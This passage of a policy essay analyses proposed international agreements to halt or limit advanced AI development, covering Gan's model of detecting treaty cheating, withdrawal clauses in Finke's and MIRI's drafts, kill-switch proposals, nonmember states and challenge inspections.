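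Gan's model estimates how much time other countries would have to respond to a defection. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A secret program that starts one year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years takes 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI has visibly changed.

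Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter such a program. In the illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from an advance that its rival does not answer, and 1.0 from the open race that follows if the rival finds out in time. If *p* is the chance of timely detection, cheating stops paying when:

*1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5, so p = about 32 percent*

A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter a government that reasons this way. But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed 68 percent of the time. The nuclear rules can tolerate that, but an agreement that cannot survive a single success has to stop cheats as well as deter them. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 1 percent would take about twelve times as much monitoring, which is roughly seven times the most that either country in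 the example would pay for.

The time to respond keeps shrinking, so deterrence alone requires more and more monitoring. Eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits to its members.

| Assumptions in Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
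| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

Gan chose many of these inputs, so the results in months are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the model, a leader that paused for three years while the follower cheated would fall behind but still finish first after restarting.

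The general pattern is more reliable. Faster growth in computing power gives everyone less time to answer a violation, and nearly equal rivals have the least time. This is a problem for the superintelligence draft, which might have to last for decades and would let monitored factories keep making chips.

The design of the chips could also affect how much a country gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares chips that only report what they are doing with chips that block forbidden work. If one country secretly learned to bypass the restrictions, it could build a lead while its rival worked to unlock its own chips. Chips that only report would let the rival respond sooner. If the reports arrived almost immediately, a country would gain from cheating only if it could win within hours.

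### Leaving the agreement

Finke proposes a five-year agreement. A new organization would use that time to work out when members could safely raise the limits. If members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events, as under the NPT, but on four months' notice instead of three.

Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and members should be free to resume work before that country finishes its data center. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the exit clause, partly because of the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

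This makes sense for an outsider that still has to build, but it works less well against a member that cheats. The cheater gives no notice, while a member that discovers the cheating might have to wait four months before lawfully resuming its own work. In Gan's example, a delay that long would make the agreement unworkable after about the fourth month. An AI agreement would need a separate rule that allows a much faster response to a proven violation. Finke also acknowledges that companies expecting a fixed term to end could spend the last part of it preparing to race.

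Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, under supervision. Other countries could still use force against it afterwards if it worked toward superintelligence. These terms are meant to prevent a country from leaving with its chips and equipment, as North Korea left the NPT with its reactor and fuel. But a government that had decided to race to superintelligence would be very unlikely to spend a year dismantling its data centers. If that government were the United States or China, nobody could make it comply without risking a major war.

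Some supporters of Plan A would instead build the penalty into the data centers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that each country could use on the other's new computing power. Another option is to build American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Either way, a country that broke the deal would lose what it had built under it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hesitate to sign if a breakdown could wipe out a growing part of their economies. The plan also has few steps between complaining about a violation and destroying the other side's investments, which could turn an ordinary dispute into a crisis.

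### Countries that never join

India, Israel and Pakistan built their nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and the superintelligence draft tries to stop countries from doing the same with AI. Members would refuse to supply outsiders with AI chips or the machines that make them. *Article VI*, an *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary on a version of the draft, suggests that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. MIRI expects the chips that outsiders already own to wear out or become obsolete, and would offer supervised computing power to countries that join.

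These measures could hold back most countries for years if the United States, China and the main chip suppliers all took part. MIRI itself lists several ways they could fail. Skilled researchers might move to a country outside the agreement, members might secretly sponsor work there, and better algorithms might reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

As a last resort, the draft would let any member sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb it, whether or not the target had joined. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. The attacker would need "credible evidence", but the agreement's council would review the decision only afterwards. In 2002, American intelligence agencies mistakenly thought they had such evidence about Iraq. After a similar mistake, members might break their promise not to retaliate.

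MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good historical examples of how to deal with such countries, but both are discouraging for an agreement that could not survive one successful defection. Sanctions did not keep North Korea from getting the bomb, and after attacks on Iran in two successive years, inspectors still cannot verify its uranium.

### Violators with powerful friends

Many arms control treaties let members demand a "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspicious site. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied verification in 33 treaties and report that governments tend not to use this right when a great power backs the violator. They give no figures, but China's protection of North Korea in 2003 makes the claim easy to believe. The IAEA did demand a special inspection of North Korea in 1993, but the agency's head made the request,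 so no rival government had to make the accusation.

The superintelligence draft is vulnerable to the same problem. It would give inspectors access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but the United States or China could use its veto to protect a friendly country as easily as itself.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a network to monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unexplained pattern would automatically trigger an inspection, so no one would have to make an accusation. This is probably the best available answer to the problem of patrons. It would also produce false alarms, because other industries use a lot of power too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the rules would need constant revision.

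An automatic trigger still cannot force a country to admit inspectors. After North Korea refused an inspection, diplomats had 13 years before its first nuclear test, but a country that refused an AI inspection might need only months to finish training its model.
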